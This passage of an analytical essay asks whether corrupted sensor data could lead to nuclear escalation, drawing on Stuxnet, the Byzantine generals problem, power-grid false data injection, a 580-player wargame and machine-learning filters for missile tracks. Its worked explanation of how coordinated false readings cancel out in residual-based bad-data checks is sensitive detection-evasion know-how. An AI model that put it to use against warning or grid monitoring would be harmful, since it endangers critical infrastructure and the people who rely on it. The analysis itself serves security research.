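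Enrichment is steady and repetitive, so Stuxnet could replay 21 seconds of recorded readings for two hours. The malware waited about thirty days for the cascades to settle before recording. Activity at a warning centre varies more. NORAD held more than four routine missile conferences a day in 1979, mostly about real objects. An attacker replaying data from a quiet hour would risk leaving out a test launch or a piece of falling debris that other people knew about.

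The largest difference is that the engineers at Natanz had months to investigate, while a missile warning crew has minutes. This doesn't make the crew worse off in every respect, because extra time is useful to people who have an independent source to check. The months did not help the engineers much because they kept relying on corrupted readings. In 1979, officers needed only about a minute to see that satellites reporting over a separate line showed no launches. A crew without such a source would be worse off than the engineers, because the deception would have to last only until the president decided.

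### Hiding a real event and inventing a false one

Natanz offers only limited evidence about false attack warnings, because Stuxnet hid real events rather than inventing false ones.

To hide the sabotage, the attackers needed the operators to carry on as usual, and normal readings gave the operators no reason to do otherwise. A false warning works only if people act on it, and an alarm prompts them to telephone other command posts and check the sensors. That engineers accepted false normal readings for months is therefore poor evidence that officers would accept a false warning without questioning it.

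Stuxnet also left physical evidence that a missile that existed only in falsified data would not. Broken centrifuges accumulated at Natanz until inspectors noticed them, regardless of what the operators' screens showed, whereas a false missile warning would leave no wreckage to find.

Replay is also of little use for faking a nuclear missile attack. Stuxnet could record genuine readings because the plant produced them all day, but nobody has a recording of a nuclear missile attack. An attacker would have to fabricate one, with satellite and radar data that agreed with each other. The closest thing to a recording is an exercise scenario like the one that reached NORAD's screens in 1979.

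Natanz is a much better guide to how an attacker might hide a real launch, by showing a warning crew an empty sky while missiles were in flight. The crew would have no more reason to investigate than the Iranian operators did. Lindsay mentions reports that Israel used cyber operations against Syrian air defences during its 2007 raid on a nuclear facility, which would be a closer military precedent, but he describes the defences as disabled, which would make it a destructive attack.

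The two deceptions would also lead to nuclear use in different ways. Leaders who believed an invented attack might launch by mistake. If false data instead showed them no attack, they would have no reason to launch, and the danger would come from an opponent that escalated deliberately because it was confident it could hide an attack from them.

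## Why extra sensors may not expose false data

The engineers at Natanz had no accurate reading to compare with the false ones. Extra sensors could provide one, but the number needed depends on how the faulty ones fail. If a radar stops transmitting, everyone notices and one spare can take over. If it keeps transmitting but reports an object at 130 kilometres that is really at 100, one spare leaves the operators with two different readings and no way to tell which is right. With a third radar, they can accept the reading that two of the three agree on.

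To tolerate *f* faulty sources, operators need *f* + 1 sources if the faulty ones go silent and 2*f* + 1 if they report false values. Both figures assume that somebody reliable receives all the reports and counts the votes. American warning data goes to several command posts, and if they had to agree by exchanging messages, the number needed could rise to 3*f* + 1.

| What goes wrong | Number needed | One faulty | Two faulty |
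|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sources go silent | *f* + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Faulty sources report false values to one reliable judge | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Sites must agree among themselves, and faulty ones send false messages | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 7 |

### Traitors among the generals

The last row comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, whose funders included the US Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command. They imagined generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent.

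Three generals cannot do this if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him the commander ordered a retreat. If the second lieutenant is lying, the first must attack, because a loyal commander told him to. But he would receive the same two messages if the commander were the traitor and had sent opposite orders. He cannot tell these situations apart, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who was ordered to retreat must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other withdraws. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one have often led to false results in this field, and refer readers to a rigorous proof.

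The problem becomes solvable with a fourth general. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each still have two true versions. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and report truthfully, so they have the same three versions and make the same choice. In larger groups, more than two-thirds of the generals must also be loyal. If six generals could withstand two traitors, then three generals could withstand one traitor by each playing the part of two generals, which is impossible.

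In June 1980, the American command posts were in a similar position to the lieutenants because NORAD's equipment was sending them different missile counts. They managed without the equivalent of a fourth general because some of them had sensor data that did not come through NORAD.

Signed messages make agreement much easier. If nobody can forge the commander's signature or alter a signed order, a lieutenant can no longer misreport what the commander ordered. A commander who signs one order to attack and another to retreat is exposed as soon as the lieutenants compare the two. They can then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating whenever the orders conflict. Three generals can withstand one traitor, and the loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are.

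But a signature only shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. If NORAD's computers had signed their messages before the faulty chip handled them, the other command posts could have detected the altered digits, but with signatures added afterwards, the false counts would have appeared valid. Signatures would not have helped in September 1983, when the error came from the Soviet satellites.

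Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method can only guarantee that every processor uses the same value. In November 1979, for example, several command posts had matching but false information about an attack. For a missile defence system, the paper recommends redundant radars as well as redundant computing sites.

### False readings that agree with each other

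Electric power grids already have redundant sensors, and control centres routinely compare them. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, expanded a result they had first published in 2009, which shows how an attacker could defeat the comparison. It starts from a standard model of measurement:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of quantities the operators want to know, *z* is the list of meter readings, and *e* is the small random error in each reading. *H* is a table of numbers, calculated from the grid's layout, that gives the reading each meter should show for any *x*.

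Software finds the value of *x* that best fits the readings, written *x̂*. It then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the gap between the actual readings and those the meters should show if the estimate were right. If the residual's overall size exceeds a chosen threshold, the software reports bad data.

Three equally accurate radars measuring the distance to one object make a simple example. *H* is a column of three ones, because every radar should report *x* itself, and the best estimate is the average of the readings. The overall size of the residual is the square root of the sum of the squares. Suppose that the true distance is 100 kilometres, the threshold is 5, and an attacker adds 30 kilometres to some of the readings:

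| Radars altered | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Overall size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 0, +1, −1 | 1.4 |
| One | 100, 101, 129 | 110 | −10, −9, +19 | 23.3 |
| Two | 130, 131, 99 | 120 | +10, +11, −21 | 25.7 |
| All three | 130, 131, 129 | 130 | 0, +1, −1 | 1.4 |

Altering one radar's reading pushes the residual far above the threshold, and the false reading has the largest gap. Altering all three readings by the same amount leaves the residual unchanged, although the estimate is wrong by 30 kilometres. Lowering the threshold would not help, because any threshold low enough to catch this attack would also reject the genuine readings in the first row.

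When the attacker alters two radars, the software detects a problem, but the only accurate radar has the largest gap. Early methods for cleaning up grid data removed the reading with the largest gap, or residual, adjusted for each meter's accuracy, and then repeated the test. Here that would leave the two false readings, 130 and 131, which agree with each other. Liu and colleagues note that engineers already knew that related errors could make a good meter look like the worst one, and had developed better ways to find the bad readings. But these methods still used the size of the residual to decide whether there were any bad readings.

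The same thing works for any *H*. The attacker chooses an error *c* to put into the estimate and changes the readings by *a* = *Hc*. In the radar example *c* is 30, and *Hc* adds 30 to each reading. The best estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, so the new residual is:

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The two *Hc* terms cancel, leaving the original residual. The attacker has in effect replaced the readings with those of a different but physically possible situation, and the test only checks whether the readings fit some possible situation.

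An attacker can usually falsify a quantity in a power grid by altering only a few meters, because most quantities affect only a few meters' readings. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters and found that altering 10 was usually enough to put a chosen error into one quantity. A large number of sensors is therefore little protection if only a few of them respond to the quantity the attacker wants to falsify.

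The attack is hard to carry out, though. The attacker needs to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally known only to the control centres. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Liu and colleagues also used a linear approximation of power flow, which is less accurate for large grids, and they accept that experienced operators might notice something odd.

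### Why half is the limit

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, asked when software can recover the true state of a system despite false sensor readings. In their model, the system changes according to known rules, and the attacker can make a fixed set of sensors report anything. The software has no advance information about which sensors the attacker controls.

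Recovering the true value is provably guaranteed only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. For example, if two of four identical sensors report 100 and the other two report 130, then either the true value is 100 and the second pair's readings are false, or it is 130 and the first pair's are false. Both explanations require two sensors to be giving false readings and predict the same data, so no software can tell which is correct.

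Fawzi and colleagues extended the two-votes-to-one rule to sensors that measure different things and to readings collected over time. Collecting readings for longer can help software correct more false sensors, up to a point, but never as many as half. For almost all systems, in the mathematical sense, the limit is the largest whole number below half the total, which is two out of five, one out of three or four, and none out of two.

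The paper's ideal method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. In the radar example with two altered readings, it would identify the accurate radar as false, because one false sensor is a simpler explanation than two. Choosing the smallest set is right if the attacker controls only a minority of the sensors, which is not the case here.

Some systems can correct false readings from far fewer than half their sensors. Fawzi and colleagues showed that a system can correct *q* false sensors only if any two different states produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. If only 10 of a grid's 1,122 meters respond to some quantity, false readings from five of those 10 can make its true value impossible to recover from a single set of readings, even if the other 1,112 meters are accurate.

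*A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives the same limit and describes related methods that allow for random noise, delays and poor synchronisation. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) claims to recover the state even when more than half of the sensors are false, if the system meets an extra condition about how much the remaining sensors reveal. The method cannot work against every attack. If two of three identical sensors are false by the same amount, the data is the same as if only the third were false, even though any one accurate sensor could determine the state. A method that beats the limit must rule out some attacks or use other information.

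### Two kinds of sensor

The American rule of dual phenomenology relies on two kinds of evidence, and with only two sources, software cannot correct even one that is false. If the satellite data show missiles and the radar data show none, the satellite data may be false, or somebody may have suppressed the radar data during a real attack. Comparing the two shows that something is wrong, but not which source is false. If both are false in a consistent way, the comparison will not detect the problem.

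Making false heat and radar data consistent would take work, because the two kinds of sensor observe different parts of a missile's flight. A false heat signal would have to be followed by a matching false radar track at the right time and place. But an attacker could calculate that track using the same laws of motion that make the comparison useful.

The United States has several satellites and radar sites, but they count as only two sources here because what matters is how many an attacker can corrupt together. Fawzi and colleagues treat false data on a communication link the same way as a false sensor. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a partly censored set of US warning procedures from 2011, some of which may since have changed. The procedures describe a control station in Colorado that combined the satellite data into reports, with other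 stations able to take over. Anyone who altered the reports at the station in use could falsify the data from several satellites at once.

Under the procedures, the same report also went over a fast link and a slower one designed to survive an attack, and software discarded whichever copy arrived second. This makes the report more likely to get through, but both copies come from one satellite, so they are not independent sources. If the software discards the slow copy without comparing the two, it could also discard evidence that someone had altered the fast copy.

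Officers do not always need to know which source is false. They can decide in advance what to do when the sources disagree, as Lamport and colleagues did when they made retreat the default for lieutenants who receive no order. But with two sources, one of them false, no rule protects against both an invented attack and a hidden one. If commanders act only when both kinds of sensor report an attack, someone can hide a real attack by corrupting one kind, though inventing an attack requires corrupting both. If commanders act on either report, corrupting one kind is enough to invent an attack, but hiding a real one requires corrupting both.

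A third independent source would allow a majority vote. The American system also has sensors in space that detect nuclear explosions, and Hayes argues that they reduce doubt about whether anyone has used a nuclear weapon. But they cannot confirm an attack until a warhead has exploded. On Blair's timeline, the president must decide whether to launch the land-based missiles before then, so these sensors help only if the president is willing to wait for an explosion.

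Comparing sensors also requires keeping their readings separate. In the radar example with one altered reading, the estimate was 110 kilometres, which matched none of the radars' readings. A commander who received only that number would have no reason to doubt it. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, raise this concern about China, where military researchers want to combine data from many sensors into a single verdict. Combining data can reduce random errors and keep a system working when one sensor fails, but it can also make it harder to trace a detection to a particular kind of sensor. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology safeguard, but they rely mostly on published Chinese research and admit that it is hard to be confident about the actual rules.

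### What the models leave out

These results depend on how many sensors are corrupted, not on how hard each one is to corrupt. That is a serious omission for dual phenomenology, whose main strength is that its sensors are so different. One piece of malware might corrupt all three of a set of radars running the same software, whereas an attacker would probably need separate methods for a satellite and a radar. Two unlike sensors could therefore be safer in practice than three identical ones, even though the formula requires at least three to correct an error. The results show what an attacker could achieve by corrupting both kinds of sensor, but not how likely that is to happen.

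Other omissions make the models too optimistic. They assume the computer doing the comparison is trustworthy, so they offer no protection against Schneider's scenario, in which someone alters the result afterwards. They also assume the sensors are working and pointed at the right place. In October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported an apparent nuclear attack after a test tape simulated a launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon. According to SIPRI (2023), the overlapping radars that should have confirmed or ruled out the attack were not operating.

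Sensor coverage can have gaps even in normal operation. The procedures that Hayes examined rated a type of sensor "green" if it covered at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come, so up to a quarter of that area could lack one of the two kinds of evidence despite a green rating. Dual phenomenology is also limited because it is designed for ballistic missiles. Richter and Tom point out that cruise missiles and bombers are harder for satellites to detect because they give off much less heat than a ballistic missile's engines.

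The models also leave out most of what the people in a warning centre know. Fawzi and colleagues assume the system could be in any state, but note that prior knowledge could narrow the possibilities. An officer who knows about a scheduled test, or who thinks a surprise attack very unlikely, can sometimes choose between two explanations that fit the sensor data equally well. Odom reasoned this way in 1978, and the Bayes example showed how much the starting probability matters.

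This knowledge is harder to corrupt than a data link because much of it never passes through the warning system, but an attacker could still exploit it. For instance, officers might be quicker to explain away a real attack on a day with a scheduled missile test.

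## Would corrupted data lead to nuclear use? A 2026 analysis and a 580-player wargame

Even if false data passed every check on the sensors, it would cause escalation only if it led someone to do something dangerous. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that attacks on data are the cyber operations most likely to end in nuclear use. Most of her article is about how the structure of nuclear networks affects what an attacker can disable, but she bases this claim on a separate argument about how people behave when they stop trusting the data on their screens.

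Schneider starts from a contradiction in earlier research. Some scholars think a state worried about hackers in its nuclear command system will be tempted to strike first, while others think the same worry will make it more careful. They also disagree about whether mixing nuclear and conventional networks makes attackers hold back or makes a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear. She argues that the outcome depends on the structure of the network.

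### Hubs, pathways and shared equipment

Network theory describes a system as nodes joined by links. In a nuclear command system, the nodes include sensors, processing centres, command posts and weapons. Percolation theory deals with how many nodes a network can lose before it stops working. The internet could lose a very large number of nodes at random and keep working, because it has many small nodes and many routes between them. A network with a few large hubs and few routes between them may collapse after losing far fewer.

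States have good reasons to build the fragile kind of command system. It is cheaper and more efficient, and it gives leaders tighter control over who can order a launch.

Schneider sorts networks by whether they have a few large hubs or many small nodes, and by whether nuclear and conventional forces share them:

| | A few large hubs, few pathways | Many small nodes, many pathways |
|---|---|---|
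| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Used only for nuclear missions | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

If a nuclear-only network has a few hubs, an attacker knows exactly what it is hitting and can expect a few successes to disable the whole network for a long time. This makes a first strike look more promising. If conventional forces use the same hubs, an enemy may attack the hubs just to win a conventional war, and leave the other side afraid for its nuclear forces. With many small shared nodes, no single node is as tempting a target. But the network can become so complicated that its operators do not know where it is weak, and a small attack may have effects that surprise both sides.

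For most of the nuclear age, warning of a missile launch came from a few satellites that were rarely used for anything else. Losing them would have been disastrous, but an enemy attacking them would almost certainly have known they were part of a nuclear system. Schneider describes today's sensors as numerous, varied and often shared with conventional missions, and says their data flows into a few large processing centres. These centres are more valuable targets than the sensors. An attacker would need a separate way into each type of sensor, so she expects attacks on individual sensors to achieve little.

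The United States and Russia cut their arsenals after the Cold War, and different weapons may rely on the same electronic components or navigation satellites. A state that had secretly compromised a part used in many of its enemy's weapons might be confident enough to strike first, although Schneider thinks compromising such a part would take years of work on the supply chain. She is more worried about a crew on high alert whose aircraft or missile starts to malfunction, and who must decide quickly whether the fault is the start of an attack.

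There are few command posts, and orders flow from them in one direction. Schneider considers them the hardest targets for a cyberattack and the ones that would give an attacker the strongest incentive for deliberate nuclear use. Among the links between command posts, sensors and weapons, cables on a country's own territory are the most secure, while satellite links are easier to interfere with because their ground stations are often in fixed places. For the radio links, she most fears that somebody will insert false information, such as a deepfake, and that the confusion will spread until nobody trusts the system.

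### Does the network argument support the claim about data?

Schneider concludes that cyberattacks on data are the "most likely and therefore most dangerous." Here she calls attacks dangerous because they are likely, but earlier in the article she calls command posts the most dangerous vulnerabilities because losing them would be so serious, even though attacks on them are the least likely to succeed. Fully comparing the risks would require the probability of each kind of attack and the probability that it would lead to nuclear use. She gives no figures for either, and nobody has reliable ones.

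The network theory does little to support the claim. Percolation theory models the loss of nodes, but a corrupted node stays in place and keeps sending false data to everything connected to it. Extra pathways may therefore only spread that data further.

Schneider concedes that software should be able to discard a few bad sensor reports, but in a footnote she excludes warning that depends on a single source, such as a small number of satellites able to detect the heat of a launch. American warning nearly fits that description in its first minutes, so her reassurance is weakest for the data that could start a false alarm. She adds that buying many sensors from one supplier could give them all the same weakness.

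She also concedes that people have so far been overly cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially those connected with cyber weaknesses. She bases this on the history of Cold War false alarms, none of which an adversary is known to have caused, and on a wargame she ran with two colleagues, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). As the article describes the game, it contained no false alarms, so it cannot show how people would respond to one.

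### Deception or lost trust?

Corrupted data can deceive leaders or destroy their trust in accurate data, and Schneider's article is mostly about the loss of trust. She says this could make the chance of accidental nuclear use "extraordinarily high", even if the manipulation were small.

This reasoning has a gap, because a crew that distrusts its screens should also distrust a warning of attack. But fear could lead to higher alert and delegated launch authority, after which a minor malfunction could be enough to cause a disaster. Schneider gives this example in her conclusion. However, the malfunction in her example is degraded equipment, and the alert comes from fear of cyberattack in general, so the sequence could occur without any false data.

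She said more about deception in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a podcast interview about the article. As a young lieutenant in South Korea in the early 2000s, she watched a display for signs of a North Korean attack and had to call the general if she saw any. When a track appeared to be heading south, a more experienced colleague told her that few sensors were operating at that time of day and that they tended to fail in particular ways. She could disbelieve that track and still trust the rest of the display, but she said that with the number of sensors in use today, she would have to believe everything or nothing.

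An officer who believed everything would be easy to deceive. Schneider added that AI systems tend to present their outputs with confidence, which could make people wrongly certain of corrupted information. She said this argument was not in the article and would have to wait for the next article.

In the same interview, Schneider said that, on the historical evidence, deliberate escalation is the most likely route to war, with very few examples of inadvertent or accidental escalation. But her article suggests that cyber operations against nuclear systems are perhaps more likely to lead to inadvertent or accidental use than to deliberate use. New networks could have changed the odds, but the historical record she cited in the interview does not support the article's ranking.

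### Who could get in, and why would they?

The claim that attacks on data are the most likely kind depends on attackers being able to reach the data. Schneider expects access to become easier as armed forces learn to deliver malicious code by radio, particularly against centres that collect a lot of data by radio. She also writes that radio attacks require the attacker to be physically close and would be hard to use against many different links. Her prediction is plausible, but it is based on a developing technology rather than a known break-in.

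James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that nuclear networks are "almost certainly among the most secure anywhere". He adds that technical experts broadly agree that perfect security is impossible. Keeping nuclear networks separate helps, but every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has aircraft, missiles or other systems that can deliver both nuclear and conventional weapons, and these can connect nuclear networks to conventional ones.

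Experts disagree even about a single country's system. Acton quotes Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov, who judged in *Entanglement* that Russia's nuclear command systems are isolated, highly protected and "in all probability" not vulnerable to cyberattack. They made an exception for the radio channels used to control satellites, especially early-warning satellites. Another Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, said in 2016 that cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they could paralyse the entire command system.

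States have wanted this kind of access. Lindsay describes Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme that combined electronic warfare and information operations to weaken Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. He also cites reporting that the United States may have remotely manipulated data inside North Korea's missile systems. In 2013 the head of US Strategic Command said he was very concerned about a cyberattack on American nuclear command and control. None of this shows that anyone has altered another country's warning data.

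Confirmed break-ins on other military networks are poor evidence about nuclear ones. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that somebody had hacked into its military networks. According to Acton, a White House official recalled that the government assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. The case shows how easily a government can blame the wrong country in a crisis, but not that anyone could have reached the systems that handle nuclear warnings.

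Few states would also have a motive to fake a nuclear attack. If the false missiles appeared to come from the attacker's own territory, the retaliation would land there. A third country might hope to set two rivals against each other. During the Cold War, American strategists sometimes worried that China would secretly fire missiles at one or both superpowers for this purpose, but Acton calls the idea absurd because China would also have suffered from the resulting war. He thinks a third country's cyber operation could now cause such a war by mistake.

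States have much better reasons to hide a real attack. Acton suggests that a state might try to blind its enemy's early-warning system just before striking the enemy's nuclear forces. A state fighting a conventional war might also falsify battlefield information, for instance to conceal troop or aircraft movements. If nuclear and conventional commanders used the same system, the false data could reach nuclear commanders the attacker never meant to deceive.

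### Attacks on shared systems in a conventional war

Acton's main argument about escalation, in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), does not require false data. He points out that conventional weapons can increasingly threaten command and intelligence systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces, including those in space or far from the fighting. In a war between the United States and either Russia or China, both sides would have strong reasons to attack such systems to win the conventional fight. These attacks would also weaken the victim's ability to control its nuclear forces, even if the attacker did not intend to.

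Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these "incidental attacks" and identifies several trends that make them more likely or more dangerous. Conventional weapons are improving, nuclear forces rely more on shared equipment, and the American system has fewer backups than during the Cold War. All three countries are also developing conventional war plans that include attacks on the enemy's command systems.

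This makes entanglement an escalation risk comparable to data corruption. An attacker could trigger escalation by firing a missile at a radar, without secret access to a nuclear network or any motive beyond winning the war it is already fighting.

New weapons could create more shared targets. Early-warning satellites would probably be the best way to detect the launch of a long-range hypersonic glider, which separates from its rocket and glides to its target at very high speed. If the United States deployed conventional gliders, Russian satellites previously used only to detect nuclear attack would gain a role in a conventional war, and Washington would have a new reason to attack them.

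Acton describes two ways the victim might respond. A state that feared losing its nuclear forces might use some of them first, probably in a limited strike to frighten its opponent into backing down. The United States has less reason to fear losing its forces, but could misread the purpose of the attack. American missile defences use data from the early-warning system, so if that system came under attack in a war with Russia, officials might conclude that Moscow was trying to weaken the defences before a nuclear strike. US policy in 2018 explicitly left open a nuclear response to conventional attacks on nuclear command systems.

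Cyber operations could also cause other mistakes. A state might misread spying as preparation for an attack, or malware aimed at a conventional network might spread into a nuclear one. Buchanan and Cunningham write in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) that a network's operator often cannot tell whether intruders are there to steal information or to prepare an attack. They note that analysts especially worry about a state discovering during a crisis that its adversary is inside its nuclear command network.

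That matters for data integrity attacks, because an attacker would have to get into the system and study it before altering anything. A victim that found the intruder at that stage might escalate before receiving any false data. Acton also argues that escalation might not require an intrusion at all. A good cyberattack could be invisible, so a state that believed its opponent was highly skilled could conclude, without any evidence, that it was under attack. An ordinary fault would then look like confirmation, particularly to operators who might otherwise be blamed for it.

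Critics think Acton overstates the danger of shared systems. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* notes that the United States and other countries have attacked systems capable of both nuclear and conventional missions without causing a nuclear war. Entanglement may also deter attacks, because leaders may decide that hitting a system with a possible nuclear role is too risky. The drone strike on the Armavir radar is weaker evidence for the critics than it seems. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine has none, so Russia had little reason to think that a nuclear strike would follow. Damage to the same radar during a war with the United States would have been much harder to interpret.

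Arbatov and colleagues think that politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger because they assume that any escalation would be deliberate. They also doubt that hackers could get into Russia's nuclear command systems, which suggests that one can take entanglement seriously without believing that data corruption is likely.

Acton's scenario is based more firmly on what armed forces already plan to do, but it mostly requires a war or serious crisis between nuclear powers, whereas false warning data could cause trouble in peacetime. Acton hopes that officials who are aware of entanglement will be more likely to consider a conventional motive before responding to a strike, but that awareness would not help them against an attack they had not noticed.

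### Why cyberattacks have seldom escalated

Separate research suggests that cyber operations are less likely to cause wars than many people feared. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Borghard and Lonergan quote a warning to Congress that states with offensive cyber weapons might escalate rapidly in a crisis because each would have an incentive to strike first. Researchers have since looked for this pattern in conventional wars, wargames, survey experiments and databases of cyber incidents. Schneider's review of this work finds no link between cyber operations and more violent crises, and some cases in which they seemed to calm a crisis.

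One explanation is that cyberattacks usually do little lasting physical damage and provoke less emotion than bombs. Borghard and Lonergan argue that they are also difficult to prepare and maintain, which makes them poorly suited to making threats. Other scholars point out that civilian and military users often depend on the same networks, so an attacker may have its own reasons to hold back. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, says cyberspace has so far been used more for espionage that relies on long-term access than for military raids, but warns that American policies allowing pre-emptive cyber operations could change that.

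The record of restraint is good evidence about known cyberattacks but much weaker evidence about successful deception. An officer who believed that missiles were approaching would respond to the missiles, and the mild public reaction to past hacking would be irrelevant to that decision.

It is more relevant to the loss of trust. Schneider told the Texas National Security Review that when she introduced uncertainty about cyber operations into her games, players became confused and anxious and slowed down. If real leaders behaved the same way after discovering corrupted data, they would be less likely to launch in a hurry. The existing evidence therefore counts most against the mechanism Schneider develops in her article, and the deception she described in the interview remains largely untested.

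### A wargame about losing control of the weapons

The wargame by Schneider and colleagues was unusually large, with 580 players in 115 teams. The players ranged from students to a former head of state. About 71% were American, and 16% said they had nuclear expertise.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, a fictional country with the same economic and military strength as its neighbour, Other State. Both countries had nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed region, claimed the territory and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invaded Our State and prepared its nuclear forces, and the organisers told players that Other State was considering using nuclear weapons first.

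Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen types of action, and the players then answered a survey. The two scenarios took about three hours. Nobody played Other State, so the researchers could compare teams that had faced identical events.

The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. The first group was told that it had an exploit, a way to attack Other State's nuclear command system. The exploit had a high probability of success and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, but nobody knew for how long. The second group was told, in nearly identical words, that Other State had the same ability against them. The third group was told both, and a control group was told that neither side had such an exploit.

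| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit and no vulnerability | 41% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability and no exploit | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. Some teams played only the first scenario, so that 9% is at most about ten teams, and the difference between 21% and 11% reflects only a few of them. No team in either group without an exploit used nuclear weapons, which is clearer evidence that vulnerability alone did not push teams to strike first.

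In the vulnerability-only group, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made their team more restrained about nuclear weapons. No team's plan gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using them. But some of this restraint came from doubt that the weapons would work. One player said the team "didn't think we'd be able to" launch. A leader with corrupted warning data would have no such doubt, because the missiles and the means of ordering a launch would still be working.

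Having an exploit seems to have done more harm. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those that also had a vulnerability. Many players thought a covert cyberattack was less likely to escalate the crisis than other options. Forty-three teams wrote plans to disable or destroy Other State's nuclear forces before it could use them. Of these, twenty relied on a cyberattack alone, nineteen combined one with attacks by other forces, and only four relied on other forces alone.

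Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The instructions had told players that the exploit would probably succeed, which partly explains their confidence in it. The researchers also acknowledge that such a powerful exploit is unlikely to exist unless a state's command system is highly centralised. Still, players tended to trust their own exploit and play down their own vulnerability, even though the descriptions of the two were nearly identical. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command system in their second plan, although nobody had told them they could.

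According to the article, the four treatments varied only the ability to launch nuclear weapons. No team received a false missile warning or learned that its warning data might be corrupted. The players could rely on what the organisers told them about Other State's actions, and they had far longer to decide than a president facing incoming missiles. The game is therefore evidence about the threat of losing control, but not about whether leaders would believe a false warning of an attack.

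The overconfidence result may apply more directly to an attacker that wants to hide a launch, as Stuxnet hid its sabotage. Such a state would believe it had an advantage much like the exploit in the game, and might take similar risks. The game did not test this, but it gives some reason to worry about the attacker's behavior as well as the victim's response.

Some vulnerable teams also tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating nuclear launch or delegating the decision to lower-level commanders. The article quotes several such plans but does not count them, so it is unclear how common they were. One team authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. If a real government adopted this plan, an attacker would no longer need to deceive a president with a fake missile attack. A false report to one of these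 commanders that the command system had been attacked might be enough to cause a launch.

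## How AI used in warning and intelligence can be fed false data

Commanders rarely see raw sensor data. For decades, software has first sorted likely missiles from everything else. In *On the Precipice*, a Federation of American Scientists report, Hays (2026) describes how early warning radars used automated processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered echoes. By the 1970s, satellites were automatically separating missile exhaust from background heat. Newer software uses machine learning, which derives rules from examples instead of relying on engineers to write them. Some of it would also combine sensor data with intelligence reports. Both changes give an attacker new places to insert false data.

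### What is in use, in development or only proposed

The clearest public example is a filter for false missile tracks. Space Force staff follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). Most of these alarms must be far less serious than the ones that set off conference calls in 1979. The filter uses dozens of features of each track, such as its speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. In a trial with more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones and discarded no real events.

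That would still leave about 240 false tracks for every real one. The perfect record on real events is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the trial included only about 83 real events if it had the same mix of tracks as daily operations. A filter that wrongly discarded 3% of real events would have about an 8% chance of keeping all 83.

The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operational use by early 2025. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 as the date for installing it in satellite ground stations. Public sources don't make clear whether that happened. In September 2025, Space Operations Command accepted new software for processing missile-warning data, but the filter may not have been part of it. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear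 Weapons* states that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas including early-warning sensors, but it doesn't name any.

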